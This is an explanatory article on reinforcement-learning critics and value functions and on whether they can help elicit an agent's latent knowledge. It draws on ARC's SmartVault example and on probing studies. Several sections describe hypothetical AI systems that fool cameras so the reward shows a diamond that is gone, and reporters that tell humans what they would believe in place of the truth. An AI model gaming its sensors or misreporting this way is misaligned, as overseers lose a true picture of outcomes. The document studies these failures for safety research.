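# Value functions and general value functions as predictions inside agents, and what they offer for eliciting latent knowledge

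## Value, critics and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Many agents have a critic, a learned part separate from the one that chooses actions, which forecasts how much reward is still to come. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world when the people asking cannot check the answer. Critics are relevant to ELK because the agent already computes their forecasts, and anyone with access to the network can read them.

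### Reward, return and value

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. The policy, or actor, is the part that chooses actions, by giving a probability to every action available in a situation. Reward here means recorded reward, the number that the training process logs and learns from, even if it doesn't match what happened in the world. If a faulty counter in a factory registers ten finished parts when there are nine, the agent receives the reward for ten.

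In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) advise readers to think of the state as whatever information the agent has about its environment. This differs from the world state, which is how things are outside the agent, including what no sensor shows. For a guard watching a corridor on a monitor, the state is the picture on the screen, while the world state includes whether anyone is really in the corridor.

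An action that pays well now can spoil what comes later, so the agent's objective is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward eleven steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends. For example, if a vault's camera shows a diamond at every step forever, and each such step gives a reward of 1, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

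Nobody knows the return in advance, because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. A value function is its expected value. There are two common forms:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], if the agent starts in state s and follows policy π

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a], if it first takes action a in state s and follows π after that

A value function is defined for a particular policy, π. The same state can have a high value under a careful policy and a low one under a reckless policy, so a value is always a forecast about both a state and a way of behaving.

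Since the return at one step is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after, values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

The expectation averages over the actions π might choose and the rewards and next states that might result. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with an agent that moves at random on a grid of 25 squares, with γ = 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any move from one special square gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent on a square at the bottom edge, where bumps are likely and the value is −1.3. The value of the special square is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than the immediate reward of 10.

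### How the critic learns, and what the actor learns from it

In a problem as small as the grid one can solve the Bellman equation directly. In a large one a neural network has to estimate the values from experience, and that network is the critic. Waiting for the full return before correcting an estimate would be slow, and impossible in a task without an end. Temporal-difference learning instead corrects each estimate against the next one. After a single step the agent has a real reward and a new state, and the error is

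δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

Training then moves the old estimate a small fraction α of the way toward the improved one. Suppose the critic outputs 4 for some state, the next step gives a reward of 1, and the critic outputs 6 for the state that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, the improved estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the error is 2.4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.24. Over many steps, the estimates for earlier states come to reflect the distant rewards they lead to.

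The actor learns from the same error. A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted, so training makes the action just taken more probable in that state, while a negative δ makes it less probable. The actor's weights θ change by β δₜ ∇ log πθ(Aₜ | Sₜ), where β is a step size and the gradient is the direction that raises the probability of the action. Current methods add much to this scheme, but *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still covers two widely used ones, PPO and SAC, alongside actor-critic learning.

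Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values, which are predictions of rewards, as secondary. A critic is trained to reduce its errors in predicting recorded reward. Facts about the world that do not affect recorded reward do not affect those errors either, which limits what one can hope to find in a critic.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the ELK problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates it. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A second model, trained on human ratings, scores how good the predicted footage looks. A search procedure evaluates many sequences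 of actions this way and carries out the one with the best score.

The search ranks footage, which can look fine even when the diamond is gone. Some action sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. If these score as well as real protection does, the search will not favor real protection over them. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system could find plans that defeat every sensor, and because they consider a sensor race against one's own AI dangerous in itself.

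Their hope depends on the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it. The predictor could hardly do so without taking the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and work with a list of signs. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that the model achieves a lower loss (the error score that training minimises) because of this correlation. They consider only plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

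One could get at this knowledge by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) and answers questions in ordinary language. People can train the reporter on scenes they fully understand, in which a weak AI works the actuators and any tampering is obvious. They have to hope that it also answers honestly about scenes they do not understand.

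That hope can fail because two very different reporters do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues show this by imagining that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's variables might record what occupies each point in space, while one of the human's records where the diamond is. One reporter, the direct translator, works out the human's variables from the predictor's, and so reports what the predictor knows. The other, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions, runs the human's own inference on them, and reports what a human would conclude. The two reporters answer the question of whether the diamond is still there as follows.

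| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can supply reliable training data. In those rows the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers, so their loss is identical and the data provide no basis for selecting the honest one. If the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

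### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. In one of ARC's proposals, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scenes, knowing which trick was used. A reporter can still match these labels by simulating a human who checks for every trick a person could think of. It fails only when the AI uses a trick that no human would understand, and no labels exist for those cases.

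ARC therefore turned to differences in how the two reporters work. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The direct translator can use earlier variables that represent the diamond, so a penalty for relying on late variables should favour it. Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, a human will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the theft happens, and that is still undecided. A reporter penalised for using late variables can therefore answer "safe" by predicting what the human will believe.

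In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197, awarded prizes to 32, and found a counterexample to every main family of proposals. One family used the idea that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, whereas the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalizing abrupt switches would catch the human simulator if similar worlds produced similar activations in the predictor, but they need not. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, adding a "not" could barely change the activations even though the sentence would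 then describe a very different world.

These counterexamples are hypothetical, and ARC required only that they be possible, not likely. They show that a proposed method isn't guaranteed to work, but they are weak evidence about what ordinary training would produce.

The same caution applies to a more general result from June 2026. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define ELK for agents that answer questions, and call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. Their evaluator need not be human, so they call ARC's human simulator an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is right throughout training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator instead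 of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal under all changes of circumstance will be the evaluation simulator.

In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's judgement, and the two differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem does not give the probability that the agent learns to predict the engineer. It covers only methods that choose between agents by their behaviour, so it does not rule out a method that examines the computation inside an agent and prefers some computations to others.

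### Agents without a predictor

In the SmartVault, the predictor is a separate part with a known task, so it is clear where the model of the world is and where a reporter should go. Many reinforcement-learning agents have no such part. Sutton and Barto call a method model-free if it learns by trial and error without a model of how the environment will respond. An agent trained end to end in this way maps images to actions, and training adjusts everything in between to raise the return.

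Such an agent may still have something like a model of the world in its activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) contrasts systems whose designers decide where the model is with model-free systems, which have no explicit model but in which researchers have reported apparent internal representations of the world. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a procedure for finding such representations. The researchers first pick concepts that would be useful for planning in the agent's environment and train linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to detect them. They then look for signs that the agent forms and revises plans using those concepts. Finally, they alter the plan inside the network and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. They succeeded in steering the agent this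 way.

That is good evidence that a model-free agent can represent more than a fixed response to each situation. But probing is limited as a way to elicit latent knowledge, because someone has to choose the concept beforehand and supply labelled examples of it, and the labels come from cases that people can check. A probe for "the diamond is in the room" is a small reporter, and it could just as easily have learned to detect "the camera shows a diamond".

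Christiano and colleagues chose a predictor as the cleanest case, but wrote that the problem statement carries over "almost verbatim" to model-free agents. They also noted that a more realistic SmartVault might train a value function or a policy to guide its search. ELK would matter for those networks too, but they set that complication aside.

If an agent has a policy but no predictor, people have no predicted footage to inspect before it acts. They can attach a reporter to any layer of the policy network, but nothing indicates at which layer the agent has worked out what is going on. The argument that the system must know about the tampering is also weaker. A predictor needs some account of what happened to the camera to get the footage right, whereas a policy only has to choose an action that earned reward in the past. An agent that once covered the camera with a picture and was rewarded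 for it can learn to do so again without any internal variable for where the diamond went.

The critic is the closest thing to an explicit forecast in an agent of this kind. Its output has an exact definition, and every training step tests it against what followed. But that output is a single number about reward. In the vault where the agent is rewarded for footage of a diamond, the critic predicts how much such footage lies ahead, not whether the diamond is there. Temporal-difference learning can also predict signals other than reward. Sutton and Barto point out that it can learn long-term predictions of weather, life spans or election results, and general value functions use it to make forecasts of this broader kind.

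The critic may help with ELK for some questions. Working out which ones requires distinguishing the number the critic outputs, the network that computes that number, and the world the number is meant to describe. The critic's activations may contain information that the number omits. The critic and the policy may also each learn things the other doesn't, because they have different tasks even when they see the same images. And a forecast of recorded reward can be perfectly accurate even when the diamond is no longer in the building.

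## What a critic's number asserts

Suppose a critic outputs 9 for the situation an agent is in. The number can be right or wrong only as a statement that, if the policy being evaluated runs from here, recorded reward will total 9 on average, with later rewards discounted. The statement is true if the policy's value function equals 9 for that situation.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) uses this to argue that value functions are a good form in which to store knowledge. Sutton and colleagues wanted robots to learn from their own sensors, without human labels, and still end up with knowledge that has a definite meaning. The world and the policy determine what the return would be if the agent followed that policy, and the critic's output is an estimate of that return. Its accuracy is how close it comes to the correct value, measured, for example, by the average squared error over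 many states and actions. Sutton and colleagues concede that people can rarely measure this error exactly, but the output's meaning doesn't depend on whether anyone can.

Each part of the statement limits what counts as a test of it. "On average" means that one run rarely shows whether the forecast is correct, since a forecast of 9 can be correct even if no run ever returns 9. "This policy" means that a run in which the agent behaves differently doesn't test the forecast. "From here" refers to the agent's state, not the world state. If two vaults look identical to the agent, the critic must output the same number for both, and the correct number is the average of their values, weighted by how often the agent meets each.

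### The small vault

We can compute these numbers for a simplified version of the SmartVault. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at which the camera shows the diamond, and γ is 0.9. It can choose between two plans, Guard and Screen. Guard tries to protect the diamond and succeeds with probability 0.9; when it fails, the camera shows an empty vault throughout. Screen hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and a thief takes the real diamond.

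A camera that shows the diamond forever gives a return of 10, so the two values are

Q(Guard) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Q(Screen) = 10

A critic that outputs 9 and 10 predicts recorded reward correctly, and an agent that acts on those values will choose Screen. But neither number gives the diamond's location. Screen would still be worth 10 if the thief never came and the diamond stayed in the vault behind the picture.

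### Value and the quantities it resembles

Value differs from reward in looking ahead: a state can pay nothing now and have a high value because of where it leads.

A reward model, such as the one that rates predicted footage in the SmartVault, scores a piece of behaviour or an outcome by estimating how a person would judge what they are shown. The score need not involve the future. When developers use such scores as rewards, the critic forecasts the total of the scores still to come. This forecast can be correct even if the scores are wrong about the world.

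Advantage is an action's value minus the state's value, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Adding 100 to every value in a state leaves every advantage there unchanged, so an advantage contains no information about how good the situation is overall.

A value is a probability of success only under special conditions. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) studies one such case, where the only reward is a 0 or a 1 at the end. The average return from a state is then the share of attempts from that state that succeed, though "success" means whatever earns the 1.

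Utility measures how good an outcome is according to what a person cares about. A reward is a designer's attempt to express utility as a signal a machine can record, and the attempt can fail. In the vault, the owner cares about the diamond, but the reward depends on the picture.

The table gives these quantities for the two plans. The advantages are for a policy that picks each plan half the time, which gives the state a value of 9.5. The utilities are for an owner who assigns 1 to keeping the diamond and 0 to losing it.

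| Quantity | Guard | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the first step | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value | 9 | 10 |
| Advantage | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Probability that the camera shows the diamond throughout | 0.9 | 1 |
| Owner's expected utility | 0.9 | 0 |

Only the last row favours Guard, and no amount of extra accuracy in the critic would supply it.

### What the sum leaves out

A return reduces a whole future to one number, and the value function averages that number over many possible futures, so much of what a person might want to know is lost.

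Timing is one example. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step is worth the same as a reward of 0.9 now. Suppose the vault's camera is certain to be dark for one step and then show the diamond on every later step. The return is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as the value of Guard. Someone who knows only that the value is 9 can't tell a brief camera fault from a one-in-ten chance of losing the diamond altogether.

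The sum also omits how the reward is produced. Locking the door and posting a watchman would both be worth 9 if each kept the diamond nine times in ten. A real diamond and a picture of one contribute the same 1 per step. Two worlds can differ in these ways and still have identical value functions, which researchers call value equivalence.

Finally, a value predicts return under only one policy, π, and even Qπ(s, a) lets only the first action differ from it. An operator who plans to switch the agent off or replace its policy partway through needs a forecast that this critic does not provide.

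### How closely real critics match the true value

The values in the vault example are exact. A trained critic only estimates such values, and its training never compares the estimates with the true values. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines a critic's error as its distance from the true value, then uses sampled returns as the training target because the true value is unknown. In temporal-difference learning, the target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, so a critic can match its targets closely and still be wrong about the true value.

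To check a critic, researchers put the agent back into the same state many times, let the policy run, and average the returns to get a Monte Carlo estimate. This is practical mainly in simulators, where they can restore a state exactly.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made an early check of this kind in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, using simulated walking robots trained with PPO and a related method, TRPO. On held-out states, the critics predicted the kind of target they were trained on with little error but missed the true value by about 50%. On the training states, both errors were small, which suggests that the networks had fitted the returns in the training data without learning the underlying value function.

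These inaccurate critics were still useful. In PPO and TRPO the critic supplies a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return to make the actor's updates less noisy. Ilyas and colleagues found that agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents that used the critic, although a baseline fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy reduced the noise much more than the critic did. The critics in this experiment were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the 50% figure may not be typical of larger ones. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, found that value networks still struggled to fit the actual return. They searched among slightly altered copies of the network for one that predicted better, and the resulting policies also earned more.

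Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that critics often err in a consistent direction that depends on how they are trained. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) tested value networks on 57 Atari games. Its baseline, Double DQN, has no separate actor, so the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. Double DQN's estimates, averaged over the states in completed episodes, exceeded the returns in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward.

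The overestimation comes from taking the maximum over actions. Suppose three actions are each worth 5, and the network's estimates are 4.7, 5.1 and 5.4. The next update treats the state as worth 5.4, and the excess spreads to the states that lead to it. Double DQN reduces this effect by choosing the action with the current network and evaluating it with an older copy, but the two networks have similar errors. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions, each evaluating the actions the other selected. This reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games without eliminating it. When they put the two functions in entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low instead.

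Their figures are averages, so an estimate that is too high in one state cancels one that is too low in another. The averages show a bias, but the error in a given state may be much larger. The "recorded reward" in this experiment is also clipped to between −1 and 1 during training, so an event worth 400 points counts the same as an event worth 1 point. Even a correct forecast of the clipped total can therefore be far from the game score.

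In simulated robot control, some algorithms guard against overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate. DDPG, an older method with a single critic, noticeably overestimated returns in most of the environments in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025). With two critics, the estimate tends to be too low instead. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) compared the critics of SAC, a standard two-critic method, with Monte Carlo returns after a million training steps on four tasks in which simulated bodies learn to run or walk. The average errors were −55 on HalfCheetah, −14 on Walker2d, +2 on Hopper and −14 on Ant. The HalfCheetah agents earned about 10,000 per episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, both common settings, the discounted return from most states is about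 1,000, which would make the critic about 5% too low.

Researchers cannot restore a physical robot's state exactly, so they have to compare the critic's estimate with the return of the one run that took place. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does this for five tasks, including pressing, insertion and assembly, in episodes where a person stepped in to correct the robot and the task then succeeded. During the poor stretches of behaviour, the critics trained with an existing method, HIL-SERL, overestimated the return on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. The proposed explanation is that training passes the reward for the final success back to the robot's bad moves, even though a person had to rescue the attempt.

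### Accurate totals and accurate comparisons

An agent can do well with a critic whose overall level is wrong, because choosing an action depends only on differences between the actions' values. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves SAC's policy updates unchanged. In its experiments, critics that learned advantages instead of full values did no better than ordinary ones, so having to fit the level was not limiting SAC's critic.

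In *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning*, Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos (2026) found that agents can perform well even when their critic's estimates are inaccurate. Their variant of SAC is designed to lower its value estimates by an amount that varies with the state and action. Of the five methods whose critics they checked, it had the largest gap between critic and Monte Carlo return on three of four tasks. On two of those three, its agents still did well, earning the highest return of all on Ant and the second highest on Humanoid. On Walker2d, several methods had both smaller gaps and higher returns, so these results don't show that accuracy is irrelevant. *Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) reports that, in one of its datasets, the critic with the lowest prediction error did not produce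 the best policy.

Some of the gaps that Roditis and colleagues measured may not be errors in the ordinary sense. SAC-style training adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the reward, and the critic's targets include that bonus. The Monte Carlo returns included only the reward and came from a deterministic version of the policy. Before calling such a critic wrong, one has to specify which total it predicts and under which policy.

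The opposite failure, an accurate level with inaccurate differences, matters more to anyone using a critic to learn what an action would do. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator in which eight agents fight a spreading fire. Any moment of a fire can be replayed with a different action and the same random events. To test four trained critics, Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode 16 times. The critics accounted for 91 to 95% of the variation in the team's returns, but the advantages they gave to single actions were 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments, with 64 replays per action, the advantages were 20 to 42 times too large.

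Both results can hold because the team's return depends mostly on the state of the fire and on chance, and very little on one action by one agent, so an error that is small relative to the return can still be much larger than the action's effect. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases checked for each critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, yet the critic still gave them different values. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as did untrained networks of the same design. Moghaddasi could not determine whether the rankings were correct, since even 256 replays per action left too much noise. The result comes from one simulator and one family of multi-agent critics, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other agents.

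The arithmetic behind it still applies. In the small vault, a critic that outputs 9.8 for Guard and 9.2 for Screen is within 10% of the true value for both plans but ranks them in the wrong order.

Moghaddasi also gives a more basic reason to distrust comparisons. Training corrects the critic only on the action the agent took. If the network can represent any function, fitting the observed returns perfectly leaves the values of all other actions undetermined. Real networks generalise from one action to another, but not necessarily correctly. If the agent in the vault has only carried out Guard, its records contain no return for Screen. The critic could output 3 for Screen, or 12, which is more than any plan can earn, without increasing its training error.

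## Whether the critic knows what the policy knows

If a critic knows whatever the policy knows, we could learn what an agent has worked out about its surroundings by examining the critic alone. One argument that it does is that the critic forecasts how well the policy will do. This argument assumes that the forecast is accurate, that an accurate forecast requires the facts the policy acts on, and that the critic has access to those facts.

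Trained critics often misestimate the true value and can be especially poor at comparing actions. But even a perfectly accurate critic can lack facts that the policy needs. Suppose that in the small vault, Guard means locking whichever of two doors the thief is heading for. The policy has to know which door that is to carry out Guard, but the critic can value Guard correctly without knowing, because it is worth 9 either way.

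The critic can also need information that the policy can ignore. Suppose Guard fails one time in ten because the lock is worn out, and both the policy and the critic can see the lock. If Guard is the only plan available, the policy locks the door either way and can ignore the lock's condition. The critic should output 10 when the lock is sound and 0 when it is worn, for an average of 9.

| Fact about the vault | Needed to choose the action? | Needed to forecast the return? |
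|---|---|---|
| Which door the thief is approaching | Yes | No |
| Whether the lock is worn, when Guard is the only plan | No | Yes |
| Whether the diamond is still there behind the picture, under Screen | No | No |

A network can contain more information than its task requires, so only measurements on trained networks can settle what the critic and the policy each know. "Know" has the same loose meaning here as in the original ELK report.

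### One trunk or two networks

Many agents compute both the policy and the value with a single network. A shared trunk turns the observation into a set of activations, called the representation, which two small output sections, called heads, take as input. The actor head computes the action probabilities and the critic head computes the value. Other agents have two networks, each with its own representation of the observation.

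When the critic and policy share a trunk, we can partly infer what the policy knows from what the critic knows. Both heads read the same activations, so any information represented there is available to both, and a probe on the trunk does not have to target one head or the other. But each head may use only a little of that information.

Training also changes the trunk's weights to suit both heads, whose needs can conflict. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the critic's error dominates training, the representation may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. When the actor's objective dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and make training unstable. Designers choose how much weight to give the critic's error, and that choice partly determines what the shared trunk represents.

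Separate networks can diverge further, particularly in agents with memory. A recurrent network condenses everything the agent has seen and done into a memory that it updates at each step. If the policy and the critic each have such a memory, the policy's updates train the policy's memory and the critic's prediction error trains the critic's. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) notes that the two memories may diverge for this reason, although both summarise the same history.

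### What each network keeps after separation

Researchers had already found that separate actor and critic networks often perform better than a shared one. They thought this was because the two no longer compete over a shared trunk, and because the critic can reuse the same data more often before overfitting. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that separation also helps because the two tasks call for different information, so one representation generally can't be the best for both.

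Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. At each step it sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, which it accepts or rejects. A correct decision gets a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or no parts remain.

Garcin and colleagues call a representation optimal if it allows the best possible performance with the fewest distinct internal states. The actor's optimal representation has two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". These states do not encode how many parts are left, so nobody could predict the value from them.

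The critic's best representation has one state for each possible value. If each correct decision earns 1 and γ is 0.9, the value under the best policy is 1 with one part left, 1.9 with two and 2.71 with three. The value is the same whether the current part is good or defective, since the best policy decides correctly either way. The critic's representation therefore tracks the number of parts left but not whether the current part is defective. An agent acting on this representation alone could do no better than reject every part, which keeps the episode going.

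The example shows that neither task requires the other's information. It does not show that real networks discard that information, because ordinary training does not force them to use as few states as possible. To find out what they keep, Garcin and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

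H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the result is zero if X and Y are independent. They trained agents with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, using 200 training levels per game. They estimated four quantities from 4,096 sampled steps of play. Z is the representation at one step, Z′ the representation at the next, A the action taken between them, L the level, and V the discounted reward the agent went on to collect.

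| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Change in the actor | Change in the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L) | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; V) | Predicting the value | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | Identifying the action from the representations before and after it | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | Telling consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The percentages compare each separate representation with a shared one, and most of them fit the assembly line. The actor's representation has more information about actions and very little that links one step to the next. The critic's has much more information linking steps, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. It also has more information about the level, since future reward depends on what the rest of the level contains.

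Information about the level can harm the actor, which might learn rules that work only in its training levels. Garcin and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much better the policy can do on its training levels than on levels in general. The limit grows with the square root of I(Z; L) for the actor and shrinks with more training levels. So developers have a practical reason to keep some of the critic's knowledge out of the policy. In these experiments, the separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

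The row for value fits less well, because separation raised the actor's information about value by 37% even though the actor wasn't trained to predict value. The actor might have become better at extracting this information, or the observations might have contained more of it. Garcin and colleagues estimated that the actor's representation retained 89% of the observations' information about value with a shared network and 90% with separate ones, so the observations contained more of it. The critic's estimates affect which actions the actor repeats, and so which parts of the game the agent sees. A separate critic led the agent to observations that were more informative about value.

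By this measure, the critic retained 94% of the value information, and the policy retained nearly as much. The gap was much wider for the identity of the level, where the policy retained 52% and the critic 88%. Some of these fractions are probably too high, because the estimator sometimes underestimates how much information the images contain. Garcin and colleagues cap the fractions at 100% for this reason.

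The actor's share of value information also depended on its training objective. Training it to predict the game's dynamics as well lowered the share to 63%, though with a wide margin of error. An objective that arranges the representation by differences in value raised it to 99%. A related algorithm, PPG, adds a head to the actor's network and trains that head to predict value. There is therefore no general answer to how much information about value a policy contains, even for agents that play the same games.

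### Looking for value inside a policy

Mutual information measures whether information is present, but not how easily anyone could find it. In an exploratory project on the game Pong, described in a LessWrong post, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tested whether people could find a representation of value in both the policy and critic networks without being told what to look for. They reasoned that a policy network probably needs an internal representation of value to choose an action. They trained PPO agents to play against each other and mostly studied the most capable agent that had separate networks for the two.

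Their search adapted a method called Contrast Consistent Search, which looks for a direction in a network's activations that satisfies a known consistency rule. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss. If f(s) is the value of a moment from one player's side, then f(s′), the value of the same moment from the other side, should be its negative. The probe was trained to minimise

(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

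The first term enforces the rule. The second, weighted by α, keeps the probe from satisfying it trivially by outputting zero everywhere.

This procedure found directions that behaved like value in the critic's late layers, but not in the policy network. In the policy network and the critic's early layers, it tended to find directions that tracked which side of the court the ball was on or approaching. Those features obey the same rule as value, because a ball on one player's near side is on the other player's far side. They may even fit the objective better than value does, because the objective's second term favours outputs near 1 or −1, while the true value in an evenly balanced rally is near 0.

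Dumas and colleagues did recover value from the policy network when they trained probes using the critic's outputs as labels. This suggests that both networks contained information about value, but it was much less prominent in the policy network. Without labels, the probes failed because more than one feature passes the test, which is the familiar ELK problem.

The evidence is weak because Dumas and colleagues judged the probes from visualisations and did not measure how closely they matched the critic or the actual returns. They also did not examine their agents whose policy and critic shared a network. The critic was poor, giving mostly even values until the ball had passed the player. A probe could match such a critic largely by detecting the ball's position, so its success in the policy network does not show that the policy uses value to choose actions.

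### Plans that a value leaves out

The best evidence that a policy can know something its value does not reveal comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game. Each of the agent's three recurrent layers updates three times before every move and has 32 activations for every square of the board.

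Two concepts describe what the agent will do at each square. One is the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never", if the agent never does so. The labels came from the agent's later moves, so no person had to judge what it was thinking. A linear probe was then trained to predict the concept for a square from the 32 activations at that square.

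These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, which is evidence that the agent, not the probe, had computed the answers. Combined across the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the routes became more accurate with each of the 15 extra internal updates. In some examples, the agent formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

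To test whether these plans caused the behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares along the short route, and a movement direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Route being changed | Success, depending on the layer | Success with random directions of similar size |
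|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The plans also developed during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given time to wait. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some activations store future moves, and the weights connecting them encode how each action changes a position. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative activations at obstacles travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another can form.

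Two routes that earn the same return have the same value, so a value does not reveal a plan of this kind. The experiments did not compare the critic's activations with the policy's, so they do not show whether the network that computes the value also represents the route.

The Sokoban results also limit how far the Procgen figures apply to other agents. A plan normally persists across steps, so a policy that stores one should contain much information linking consecutive steps, unlike the separated actor in Procgen. The difference may come from the task, since choosing the next move in Sokoban depends on many later moves. Memory alone does not explain the difference, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrent layers. They leave open whether other kinds of agents learn to plan in other environments.

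### Critics that see more than the policy

So far, both networks have received the same observations, but they don't have to. The critic helps train the policy, and an agent can usually act without it, so designers can give the critic information during training that the policy will never have. This is called asymmetric actor-critic learning, and the extra information is called privileged.

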